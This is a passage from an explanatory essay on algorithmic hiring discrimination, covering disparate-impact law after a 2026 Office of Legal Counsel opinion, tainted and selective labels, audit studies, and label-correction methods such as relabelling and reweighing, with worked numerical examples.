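Supervisors' ratings are the obvious candidate, and they can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, a supervisor rated 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women as "good" although they sold equally well. A score that recorded only sex, with 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, would have a correlation with those ratings of (30 × 30 − 20 × 20)/2,500, or 0.20. In a sample of 100, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 4.6% of the time. The score would therefore pass at the 5% threshold, even though its correlation with sales would be zero.

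Industrial psychologists call this criterion contamination, meaning that the measure of success reflects something other than success, in this case the supervisor's opinion of women. Collecting more data makes it harder to notice. With 1,000 workers rated in the same proportions, the correlation would still be 0.20, but it would be highly statistically significant. A common check for bias compares each group's predicted ratings with the ratings it received. This check would not detect the problem either, because the score predicts that 60% of men and 40% of women will be rated "good", and the supervisor rates them in those proportions.

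The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). It rejected a validation study in which supervisors had compared pairs of workers and picked the better performer, partly because nobody could tell what standards they had used. The Guidelines tell employers to check their criteria for anything that would unfairly alter a group's scores, and to make sure that supervisors' judgements do not draw on the test scores. An employer can follow that advice if it has a good independent measure, such as output or a blind-graded work sample. If it has only its supervisors' opinions, it can train the supervisors and write clearer instructions, but it cannot tell from the ratings alone how much prejudice they contain.

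### Whether such a model would usually pass

Barocas and Selbst expected most models to pass the second step. On their reading of the cases, a court asks whether the outcome a model predicts is related to the job and whether the model predicts it reasonably well, which is what developers design it to do. If the court accepts biased performance ratings at face value, the bias strengthens the defence, because a model can easily predict prejudice that runs consistently through the records.

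Kim (2017), a law professor, argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that Title VII does not require this result. The statute forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of a protected attribute. She reads this as directly prohibiting what she calls classification bias, the use of a scheme that sorts people in ways that worsen their disadvantage along lines of race or sex. Courts developed disparate-impact doctrine mainly around the written tests of the 1970s, whose designers started with a theory about what they were measuring. For a model that starts with correlations, Kim would require the employer to show that it is statistically valid and substantively meaningful. A correlation with a job-related outcome would not be enough on its own.

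That standard suits the managers example well. The company could show that its model predicts past hires, but it could not explain why a qualified woman should score lower than a qualified man. But Congress wrote "job related" and "business necessity" into the statute in 1991 as the defence to a disparate-impact claim. A judge who adopted Kim's reading would have to treat her standard as an interpretation of those words or explain why they don't govern the claim.

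In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein are more hopeful about algorithms. They point out that a human recruiter may not know, and need not admit, why one applicant seemed better than another. People who build a model have to specify the outcome, the inputs and the training data, and an investigator can examine each choice separately. The investigator can also change one detail of an application and run it again. Collier did this at St George's, and learned more from two entries than years of reading the panel's decisions had revealed.

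Their argument depends on access, since a model may well be easier to examine than a manager's reasoning, but only for someone who can obtain the model. They call for rules that would make firms keep the data and let investigators examine the model. The *Mobley* plaintiffs have so far obtained neither Workday's bias tests nor its customers' applicant records from Workday. Maatman and colleagues advise employers to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay privileged.

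### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

At the third step of the test, the plaintiff can point to another model. Models trained on the same data can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose an employer tests two models on 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each would do the job well.

| | Model A | Model B |
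|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 (48 good, 12 poor) | 50 (42 good, 8 poor) |
| Women selected | 36 (34 good, 2 poor) | 46 (40 good, 6 poor) |
| Good workers selected | 82 of 96 | 82 of 96 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Ratio of women's to men's selection rates | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The employer gets the same number of good workers from either model, so insisting on A would be hard to justify. To find a model like B, a developer retrains the model many times with different random starting weights, features or settings, records the accuracy and selection rates each time, and looks among the accurate models for the one with the smallest gap in selection rates.

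*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one of similar accuracy almost always exists. Black and colleagues therefore argue that the law should require companies to search reasonably for one before they deploy a model in hiring, lending or housing. The company has the data, computing power and staff to do this, whereas a rejected applicant would have to build a competing model from outside. The statute does not clearly impose this duty, because it makes an employer liable if it "refuses" to adopt an alternative, and it is debatable whether a company that never looked for one has refused.

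In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) tried to define a less discriminatory alternative precisely and found that a purely numerical definition doesn't work. Once the results are known, someone can nearly always construct a model that would have done better on those particular people, so the comparison has to use data that played no part in the choice of model. Even then, small samples make the comparison imprecise. In the table, the 46% selection rate for women has a standard error of about five percentage points, so if a developer tries a thousand models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by chance. Laufer and colleagues also show that the search for a less discriminatory model is computationally hard in the worst case, though they regard this as a weak obstacle in practice. They conclude that the law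 will need a standard of reasonableness as well as a formula.

Tainted labels create a further problem because the table depends on the employer knowing who would do the job well. In the managers example, a plaintiff's proposed fair model would appear ten points less accurate than a model that copies the managers. The search works best when the labels are sound and the gap comes from arbitrary differences between models. When the gap comes from the labels, measured accuracy will count against the models that correct it. Choosing a model for its effect on one race or sex can also lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

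### The Office of Legal Counsel's three limits

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 would make each of these steps easier for employers. The Office reasons that broad liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and that the Constitution bars the government from encouraging such decisions. It therefore reads three limits into the statute and regards all three as essential.

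The first is the lenient reading of business necessity, which requires only a rational business purpose. The Office would also presume that common selection procedures are job related, such as aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the two kinds of requirement Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The Office explains that case by stressing at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at the plant. A company sued over a résumé model could presumably say that it wanted people who resembled its past hires, and a court applying this standard would have little reason to ask how managers had chosen them.

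The second limit is a "robust" causation requirement that would apply from the first complaint onwards. Plaintiffs would have to identify the specific practice and plead facts showing that it, rather than some outside factor, caused the disparity. Many applicants do not know that software scored them, let alone which feature caused the disparity. The Office would also shield businesses from liability for disparities they did not create. That would protect an employer whose model uses pay or schooling data affected by other people's discrimination, but it would apply much less clearly where the employer's own managers tainted the labels.

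Under the third limit, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would serve the employer "just as well", including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. When the measured accuracies of two models differ by less than the sampling error, it is almost by definition debatable whether the models are equally effective, so few of the alternatives that Black and colleagues have in mind would qualify without a very large test sample.

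The Office would keep disparate impact only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Under that approach, a model trained on deliberately discriminatory decisions might be one of the stronger cases for liability, because someone intended the result even if the developer did not. But a plaintiff would then need evidence of the managers' motives, which *Griggs* had not required. The opinion does not address the age statute, so it would not affect Mobley's age claim even if a court found its reasoning persuasive on race and sex.

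On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. They argue that since 1964 the statute has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not mention motive and that Kim also relies on. They say the Justice Department relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. It also uses *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about drawing electoral districts by race, which the former officials consider a fundamentally different setting. They object that a presumption of job-relatedness would let employers use screening tools, including AI, that nobody has checked against the requirements of the job.

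The former officials have the stronger argument about the text, at least on business necessity. Congress put the burden of persuasion on the employer in 1991, and a presumption that most selection procedures are job related removes much of that burden. The constitutional question is less settled, because the majority in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide whether fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify race-based action under the Constitution.

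### The Guidelines and federal enforcement

The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the work the Uniform Guidelines require. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity, and it doubts that a typical employer can understand them. A small firm could fairly make the same complaint. But an outsider would need some of these items, such as a full description of how the employer observed and recorded its criteria, to notice a contaminated criterion.

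If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines as planned, judges will still have to decide what "job related" means. They could look to *Albemarle* and to the professional standards of industrial psychologists, but employers will lose the closest thing they have to official guidance on how to mount a defence.

The EEOC has retreated elsewhere too. It supported Mobley earlier in the case (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes the administration's plan to end the annual workforce reports that tens of thousands of private employers have had to file for 60 years. Those reports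 include the kind that Beeler ordered Workday to produce. If employers stop compiling them, future plaintiffs will have one less source of evidence for the first step.

### Private suits and state laws

Applicants can still sue, because Title VII gives individuals their own right of action. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, but after receiving a notice of the right to sue, can take the employer to court even if the agency declines to pursue the matter. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that represents employers, advises its clients not to treat the Justice Department's non-binding opinion as a reason to abandon validated selection criteria.

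Some state laws reach further than Title VII. In June 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination law did not cover applicants outside California seeking jobs elsewhere. She held that Workday could be liable because it had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Under rules in force since October 2025, California employers must keep the data from automated hiring decisions for four years, and evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a claim. This gives employers some reason to disclose their tests rather than keep them privileged. Beeler held that Workday had not waived privilege by mentioning its testing outside the lawsuit, but a company that relied on favourable results in court would probably have to disclose them.

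Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if its effect is to discriminate on a protected ground, and from using postcodes as a proxy for such a ground. Connecticut followed on 1 October with a law that, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers to have an independent bias audit done within the year before they use certain automated hiring tools, and to publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can keep using a tool that shows a large gap. It also doesn't require an audit by age, which would have been more useful to Mobley's collective. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but enforcement has been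 limited. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

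## Why the records cannot show what a fair decision would have been

To remove past discrimination from a hiring file, a developer has to work out which rejected applicants a fair employer would have hired. In the managers example, 400 men and 200 women are marked "hired", but quite different histories could have produced those labels.

### Different histories, the same file

Suppose the managers interviewed applicants but kept no notes. The records show 400 women whose résumés look just like those of the 400 men the company hired, and the managers hired 200 of these women. Any of the histories below would have left the same records.

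| Women a fair process would have hired | Qualified women the managers turned away | Share turned away | Women recorded as hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | one half | 200 |
| 300 | 100 | one third | 200 |
| 200 | 0 | none | 200 |

If 400 women were qualified, all 200 rejections in this group are tainted labels, and if only 200 were qualified, none are. If 300 were qualified, the managers rejected 100 women because of their sex and another 100 whom a fair manager would also have rejected, for example because of a poor interview. All 200 have the same kind of résumé and the same label, so the file doesn't show which women suffered discrimination.

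The managers hired every man with such a résumé but only half the women. That is good reason to suspect discrimination, and a court might well infer it. But correcting the labels requires a further assumption, that men and women with the same résumés were equally good in ways the file doesn't record. Barocas includes this among the difficulties with tainted examples, noting that accepted and rejected candidates may differ in more than their protected attributes.

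Even if men and women with these résumés were equally likely to be qualified, the records do not show which labels are wrong, because the share who were qualified could be anything from half to all. If all were qualified, the managers wrongly rejected 200 women. If only half were, the managers judged the women correctly and hired 200 unqualified men out of favouritism. If three-quarters were, they wrongly rejected 100 women and wrongly hired 100 men. Depending on which is true, a developer should change the labels of 200 women, of 200 men, or of 100 of each.

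An assumption about fairness can at least rule out some explanations of how the records arose. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which records biased labelling could have produced from a fair world, if a fair world is one where both groups would receive favourable labels at the same rate. For one of its small example datasets, this origin is improbable. For another, two ranges calculated from the data overlap between 1/3 and 2/3, which guarantees that some pattern of biased labelling could have produced the records. Even so, those records may still have a different origin.

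### The general form of the problem

Let *x* stand for everything the file records about a woman apart from her sex. Let *q(x)* be the share of women with features *x* whom a fair process would have hired, and *p(x)* the share whom the managers did hire. Suppose the managers hired no unqualified women and rejected a share *b* of the qualified ones, whatever their features. Then

p(x) = q(x)(1 − b).

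The file gives *p(x)*, but *q(x)* and *b* are both unknown. Because *q(x)* is a share, it cannot exceed 1, so *p(x)* cannot exceed 1 − *b* at any value of *x*. This means *b* is at most 1 minus the highest *p(x)* in the file. Every value of *b* from zero up to that limit fits the records perfectly.

Suppose a company hired 60% of the women with strong résumés, 30% of those with average ones and 6% of those with weak ones. The highest rate is 60%, so *b* is at most 0.4.

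| Résumé | Share hired, p(x) | q(x) if b = 0 | q(x) if b = 0.2 | q(x) if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Weak | 6% | 6% | 7.5% | 10% |

*b* cannot be 0.5, because a fair process would then have hired 120% of the women with strong résumés. The file gives no reason to prefer one value between 0 and 0.4 to another. Another million records would make the estimates of 60%, 30% and 6% more precise but would still not determine *b*. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The possible explanations all imply the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

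The bound can also mislead, because it assumes that managers rejected the same share of qualified women at every level. Suppose they hired every woman with an outstanding résumé but rejected half of the qualified women whose résumés were merely good. The highest *p(x)* would be 1, so the bound would put *b* at zero and wrongly imply that they had rejected no qualified women. If the share can vary with the features, each kind of résumé has its own limit, 1 − *p(x)*, and hiring every outstanding woman does not limit the share rejected among the rest.

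The same equation appears in positive-unlabelled learning, which deals with data where a recorded "yes" is reliable but a missing one may hide either a "yes" or a "no". In medical records, for example, a diagnosis confirms a disease, but a person without one may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes a "propensity score", the chance that a true positive receives its label given its features. For the women in the file, that chance is 1 − b. The file doesn't show whether every woman with a strong résumé was qualified, but someone who knew from another source that they all were could set *q(x)* to 1 in the top row and calculate that *b* is exactly 0.4.

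Methods that correct labels rely on assumptions about how the recorded decisions relate to fair ones. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that an unbiased labelling exists and that the recorded labels came from someone who may have been biased but was otherwise trying to be accurate. Methods based on causal models assume a diagram of how sex affected each feature and decision. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) cautions that without a measurable ground truth, label corrections depend on assumptions about how the true labels are distributed in each group, which may not hold in every case.

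### No clean test set

A model that copies the managers' decisions will score better on held-out data labelled by the same managers than a model that picks exactly the qualified applicants. Developers therefore can't check an uncertain assumption in the usual way, by trying it out and testing the result on that data. Comparing error rates for men and women, a common test of fairness, doesn't help either.

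| | Model that copies the managers | Model that picks the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against recorded labels | 100% | 90% |
| Recorded hires selected (men / women) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Recorded rejections selected (men / women) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 25% |
| Accuracy against true labels | 90% | 100% |
| Qualified applicants selected (men / women) | 100% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

An auditor has only the recorded labels and so can fill in only the top three rows. On those rows, the copying model makes no errors about women or men, while the fair model appears lenient towards women because it selects 200 of the 800 whom the managers rejected. The fair model does better than the copying model on the bottom two rows, but the auditor cannot calculate those.

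To copy every decision, a model would need some detail that separates the women the managers hired from the ones they rejected, such as the name of the manager who handled the application. Without such a detail, a developer can't use accuracy to choose between a model that selects all 400 similar women and one that selects none. Half of the women are labeled "hired" and half "rejected", so each model is wrong 200 times and scores 90%.

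The four-fifths rule avoids this problem because it compares selection rates and doesn't use the labels. The ratio of selection rates is 0.50 for the copying model and 1 for the fair model. But the copying model's ratio would also be 0.50 if only 200 of the women had been qualified, and in that case its choices would have been right. The rule can therefore detect a gap in selection rates but can't identify its cause.

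*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticises work on the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy for acknowledging that labels are biased and then treating them as the truth. *Fairness On The Ground* adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to look for bias in labels assigned by people, but the method needs a source of ground truth to compare the labels with.

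### Job performance and selective labels

Training a model on job performance instead of past hiring decisions still leaves a gap in the data, because even an employer with a sound measure of performance, such as sales, has it only for the people it hired. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for this problem. It gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have skipped the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

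As De-Arteaga (2018) explains, a model trained on selective labels estimates how likely a person is to succeed given that a human decision maker has already picked them, rather than how likely they are to succeed regardless of that decision. The two probabilities can differ for a woman whom the managers would have turned away.

The missing outcomes also limit any test of a new model. Suppose 540 of the 600 people hired in the managers example did well, and a proposed model would have hired those 600 plus the 200 rejected women with similar résumés. The model's success rate could have been anywhere from 67.5% (540/800), if all 200 women had failed, to 92.5% (740/800), if all had succeeded. The managers' rate was 90%, so the company cannot tell whether the model would have done better or much worse.

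In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a small-loans company. The company could check the model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because it knew whether the borrowers they had approved had repaid. It had no repayment records for applicants whom the model would have approved but the officers had refused, and these are the people who matter in a case of past discrimination. Commenting on a paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour explains that the data can only place an untried model's performance within a range, which widens as this group's share of applicants grows.

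One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people the employer hired. This works if the managers' choices depended only on what the file records and on luck. If they also used something unrecorded, such as an impression from an interview, the people they hired may differ from the people they rejected even when the résumés match. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) treats selective labels combined with such unrecorded influences as an identification problem, like the one about *b*.

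Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants with a method they call contraction, which uses the fact that some decision makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 applicants to each of two managers. Manager A hires 60, of whom 12 do badly, and Manager B hires 40, of whom 8 do badly. An analyst takes A's 60 hires and removes the 20 whom the model scores lowest. If only 5 of the remaining 40 did badly, the model has outperformed B while selecting the same number of people. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, and it holds even if A and B noticed things that the file omits. But the model can only choose among people whom A hired. If A also rejects good women, contraction cannot show how they would have performed.

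Biased ratings can hide biased hiring. Suppose managers hold women to a higher standard when hiring, so that 90% of the women they hire do good work, compared with 75% of the men. If supervisors give a poor rating to one in six of the women who do good work, 75% of women will have good ratings, the same as the men. An analyst who compares the ratings will find no difference and may conclude that the company treats men and women equally, even though it discriminated against women in both hiring and ratings.

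### A correction that can make the unfairness worse

Some fairness corrections adjust a model until its error rates are equal across groups. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, examine what happens when the data used for the adjustment include only people whom a prejudiced process had let through. They focus on equal opportunity, which requires that people who deserve the favourable decision have the same chance of getting it in every group. A developer can meet this criterion by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

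Equalising selection rates using only the records of past hires can create a disparity between equally capable groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would all do a job well, and in each group a model scores 25 people at 0.9, 25 at 0.8 and 50 at 0.6. In the past, managers hired all 100 men but only the 50 women with scores of 0.8 or more. A developer now tests a cut-off of 0.7 on the people with performance records. It selects 50 of the 100 men and all 50 women, so it appears to favour women. To equalise the rates, the developer raises the women's cut-off to 0.85, which selects 25 of the 50 women. Both rates are now 50% in the records. Among all 200 people, however, the adjusted model selects 50 men and 25 women, while the original cut-off would have selected 50 of each.

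Kallus and Zhou consider what happens when past decision makers required higher scores from one group before its members could enter the data. They prove that, under stated conditions, a model adjusted to look fair on those data will put the same group at a disadvantage in the wider population. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the uncorrected data always led to a stricter cut-off for the underprivileged group than the full data would have.

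They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on records of the stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in those records. They estimated that in the city's population as a whole, the model would still target 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people, but 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanics and 20% of innocent white Hispanics. These estimates depend on the assumption that the bias in who appears in the records is mainly related to police precinct and race. The records showed whether each search found a weapon, which is a better label than most employers have.

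Kallus and Zhou propose to remedy this by weighting the records so that they resemble the whole population. If managers had hired 10 of the 50 good women who scored 0.6, each of the ten could count five times. An employer usually still has the applications it rejected, so it can often estimate such weights. But the method works only if the managers chose among women with the same recorded features without regard to how well they would perform, and hired at least a few women with each combination of those features. In the example they hired no women who scored 0.6, so there are no records from that group to weight.

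### What a résumé audit can measure

Researchers can get evidence about discrimination from outside employers' records by sending them fictitious applications. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 84,000 to 108 of the largest US companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. A computer randomly assigned the names and other details, including work history and education, and the researchers recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

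Black and white applicants in an employer's files may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The experiment assigned names at random, so the two sets of applications were alike on average in everything else, and a difference in contact rates beyond chance must come from how employers responded to the names.

Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. After adjustment for other details, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical standard by which they expected at most about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

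The average gap for sex was close to zero, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A developer who used a national average to correct one company's records could therefore correct them by the wrong amount or, for sex, in the wrong direction. An audit of that company would be much more informative. If the company in the managers example commissioned one and found that women's names halved the contact rate, it would be very hard to believe the history in which the company did not discriminate.

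An audit still estimates only a rate. Of the 41,806 applications with Black names, about 32,200 got no response. The 2.1-point gap in contact rates amounts to a net loss of roughly 880 contacts, so discrimination accounts for about one in 37 of the applications that got no response, but the experiment cannot show which ones. Comparing individual pairs doesn't identify them either, because the two applications in a pair differed in other details and went out at different times. An employer might have contacted only the white applicant for some other reason.

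In the earlier notation, if an audit revealed the rate of discrimination *b* exactly, the share of tainted labels among rejected women with features *x* would be b × q(x)/(1 − p(x)). In the managers example, *p(x)* is 0.5 for the women with good résumés. If *b* is one third, *q(x)* is 0.75 and the share is 0.25/0.5, or one half. The developer would know that 100 of the 200 rejections were wrong, but not which 100. If *b* is one half, *q(x)* is 1 and the share is 100%, so all 200 labels need changing. A developer who knows the rate of discrimination can identify the individual victims only in an extreme case like this one, where a fair process would have hired everyone with those features.

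Courts have a rule for this kind of uncertainty. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), which Kline and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court wrote that proof of a discriminatory pattern "supports an inference that any particular employment decision" in that period was part of that pattern. The employer can then try to show it had a lawful reason for rejecting a particular person. This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but a developer who used it to correct labels in the audit's own applications would change about 32,200 labels to correct only 880.

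Applying an audit's results to an old file requires further assumptions. The experiment covered entry-level jobs and stopped at the first contact, so it could not detect discrimination in later interviews or against applicants with other levels of qualification. It also measured how companies behaved between 2019 and 2021, so an employer whose training data go back to 2010 would have to assume that its managers' behavior had not changed.

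### Gathering new labels

If the old data leave out people the managers passed over, an employer can start interviewing some of them. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), Li, Raymond and Bergman designed a screening model to do this. Their data covered 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and only a tenth of the interviews led to a hire.

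The researchers compared two models. Both started with the applicants whom the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and learned to predict which ones it would hire. The conventional model then picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger when an applicant's features were unusual in the training data:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

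Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.12 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has 0.10 with an uncertainty of 0.04. With the bonus for uncertainty, their scores are about 0.14 and 0.18. The conventional model ranks the first applicant higher, while the exploring model ranks the second higher, and interviewing the second would teach the company more. After each round of 100 applicants, the company adds the new results to the training data, and the bonus shrinks for people like those it has interviewed.

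| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share who would be hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

On these estimates, the company would need about ten interviews per hire with its recruiters' choices, 3.1 with the conventional model and 3.7 with the exploring one. Exploration therefore takes skilled employees away from other work for longer, because some of the unusual applicants turn out to be weak. The extra time seems modest here, and the difference between the two models over time was too noisy to be statistically significant. When Li and colleagues withheld race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. A conventional model with quotas that had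 to match the make-up of the applicant pool had a much lower estimated hiring rate, about 10%.

The figures come from a simulation on old records, with no new interviews. When a model selected someone the recruiters had rejected, there was no result to add to its training data, so the researchers faced the selective labels problem themselves. They estimated the hiring rates by weighting the results of similar applicants who did get interviews. They had one good check, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot hidden weaknesses, the strict ones should have chosen better candidates than the lenient ones, but they did not.

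A more direct test used applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. This difference favors the model, but it is far smaller than the gap between 27% and 10%, and with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.2 points, it could easily be due to chance.

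The label is a bigger problem for anyone worried about taint, because "hired if interviewed" is still the company's own judgement, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases may affect it. They present their results as evidence that a model can improve decisions by the company's own standards. They could do little with job performance because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had ratings. If the company in the managers example adopted the exploring model but kept the same managers as interviewers, it would interview more women, still reject half of the qualified ones, and add those rejections to the training data.

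New labels help only if the people who assign them judge more fairly than the managers did. The company might choose 40 women at random from this year's applicants with good résumés, give each a sample task from the job, and have someone grade the results without knowing who produced them. If 38 passed, the share of qualified women in that group would be around 95%, and almost certainly above the 75% and 50% that the two milder histories imply. The company would have to pay to assess people it might otherwise have rejected, and trust that the task measures how well someone would do the job. To apply the 95% to the old records, it would also have to assume that women with good résumés were as likely to be qualified then as they are now.

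## Changing the labels or the weight of past decisions

An employer that cannot pay for new assessments can still use the earliest correction methods, which need only its existing records. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, consider cases such as an employment bureau whose records favour white men for board-level jobs. They measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable labels, and alter the training data until that difference is zero. Relabelling, which they call massaging, changes some of the recorded labels. Reweighing keeps the labels but gives some records more weight than others. After either change, the developer trains a model in the usual way.

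### Relabelling

To correct a hiring file that favours men, a developer would take these steps:

1. Train a first model on the recorded labels and use it to score everyone in the file.
2. List the rejected women from the highest score down, and the hired men from the lowest score up.
3. Calculate the number of pairs to change, M = (gap in hiring rates) × (number of women) × (number of men) / (total number of people).
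4. Change the first M women on the list to "hired" and the first M men to "rejected".
5. Train the final model on the altered file.

In the managers example the gap is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, so M = 0.20 × 1,000 × 1,000/2,000 = 100. Changing the labels of 100 women to "hired" and 100 men to "not hired" leaves 300 people of each sex marked "hired". The total stays at 600 because each woman's change is matched by a man's. Kamiran and Calders start with borderline cases so that the new labels differ from the old pattern as little as possible.

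The first model learns from the managers' decisions, so it scores qualified women at 0.5 and unqualified women near 0. The 100 women at the top of the list are therefore all qualified, and promoting them corrects 100 labels. But every hired man was qualified too, so demoting 100 of them creates 100 new errors. The file still has 200 wrong labels, but half of them now belong to men, whereas all of them belonged to women before. With less informative features, the result would be worse. If the developer could only promote 100 of the 800 rejected women at random, about 25 of them would be qualified, and the file would end up with about 350 wrong labels.

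The same records could also have come from managers who discriminated less, or not at all, and the procedure would make the same changes in each case.

| Qualified women among the 400 with good résumés | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |

In the last row nobody discriminated, and all 200 errors come from the correction.

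Counting wrong labels slightly understates how well the method works, because a model learns from the share of favourable labels among similar people, not from each label separately. After relabelling, 300 of the 400 men with good résumés and 300 of the 400 women with good résumés are marked "hired", so the final model scores both groups at 0.75. If all 800 were qualified, this is a good result, because the model no longer prefers the men and a cut-off of 0.5 would select all 800. If only 200 of the women were qualified, the model wrongly treats the two groups as equally promising.

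The choice of whom to demote can put another group at a disadvantage. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, five men and five women, of whom four men and two women were hired. To equalize the numbers, the method changes one man's label and one woman's. Among the hired men, the first model gives the lowest score to the only non-native of the country, so his label becomes "rejected" and a native woman's becomes "hired". Three men and three women now have the job, but the number of natives hired has risen from five of six to all six, and the number of non-natives has fallen from one of four to none. The ranking comes from the same records as the labels, so it can carry over a prejudice that the developer was not trying to correct.

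### Reweighing

A developer who does not want to alter labels can give each record a weight, and training then multiplies the record's error by that weight. Kamiran and Calders use

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The top of the fraction is the share of the file that a combination such as "woman, hired" would make up if sex and hiring were unrelated. The bottom is its actual share. In the managers example, half the applicants are women and 30% of all applicants were hired, so the top for hired women is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Hired women actually make up 10% of the file, so each gets a weight of 0.15/0.10 = 1.5.

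| Record | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Hired women | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Rejected men | 600 | about 1.17 | 700 |
| Rejected women | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |

The weighted hiring rate is 30% for both sexes, but the model still scores qualified women lower than qualified men if their features reveal their sex. Among the 400 qualified women, the 200 who were hired have a total weight of 300 and the 200 who were rejected have a total weight of 175. The model therefore learns to give all of them a score of 300/475, or about 0.63. Qualified men still score close to 1 because every one of them in the file is marked "hired".

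Whether reweighing helps depends on how the company uses the scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model selects all 800 qualified people, including the women, who scored exactly 0.5 without the weights. If the company has 600 vacancies and fills them from the highest score down, it hires 400 men and then 200 women, as the managers did, because reweighing raised the women's scores without changing anyone's rank.

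Relabelling and reweighing both give a rate of 30% because they keep the overall share of favourable labels the same. Kamiran and Calders chose this because they had in mind lenders and universities with a fixed number of loans or places to give. But 30% is too low as an estimate of how many people a fair process would have found qualified. In the managers example, the true rate is 40% for both sexes, and the men's recorded rate was correct before the methods changed it.

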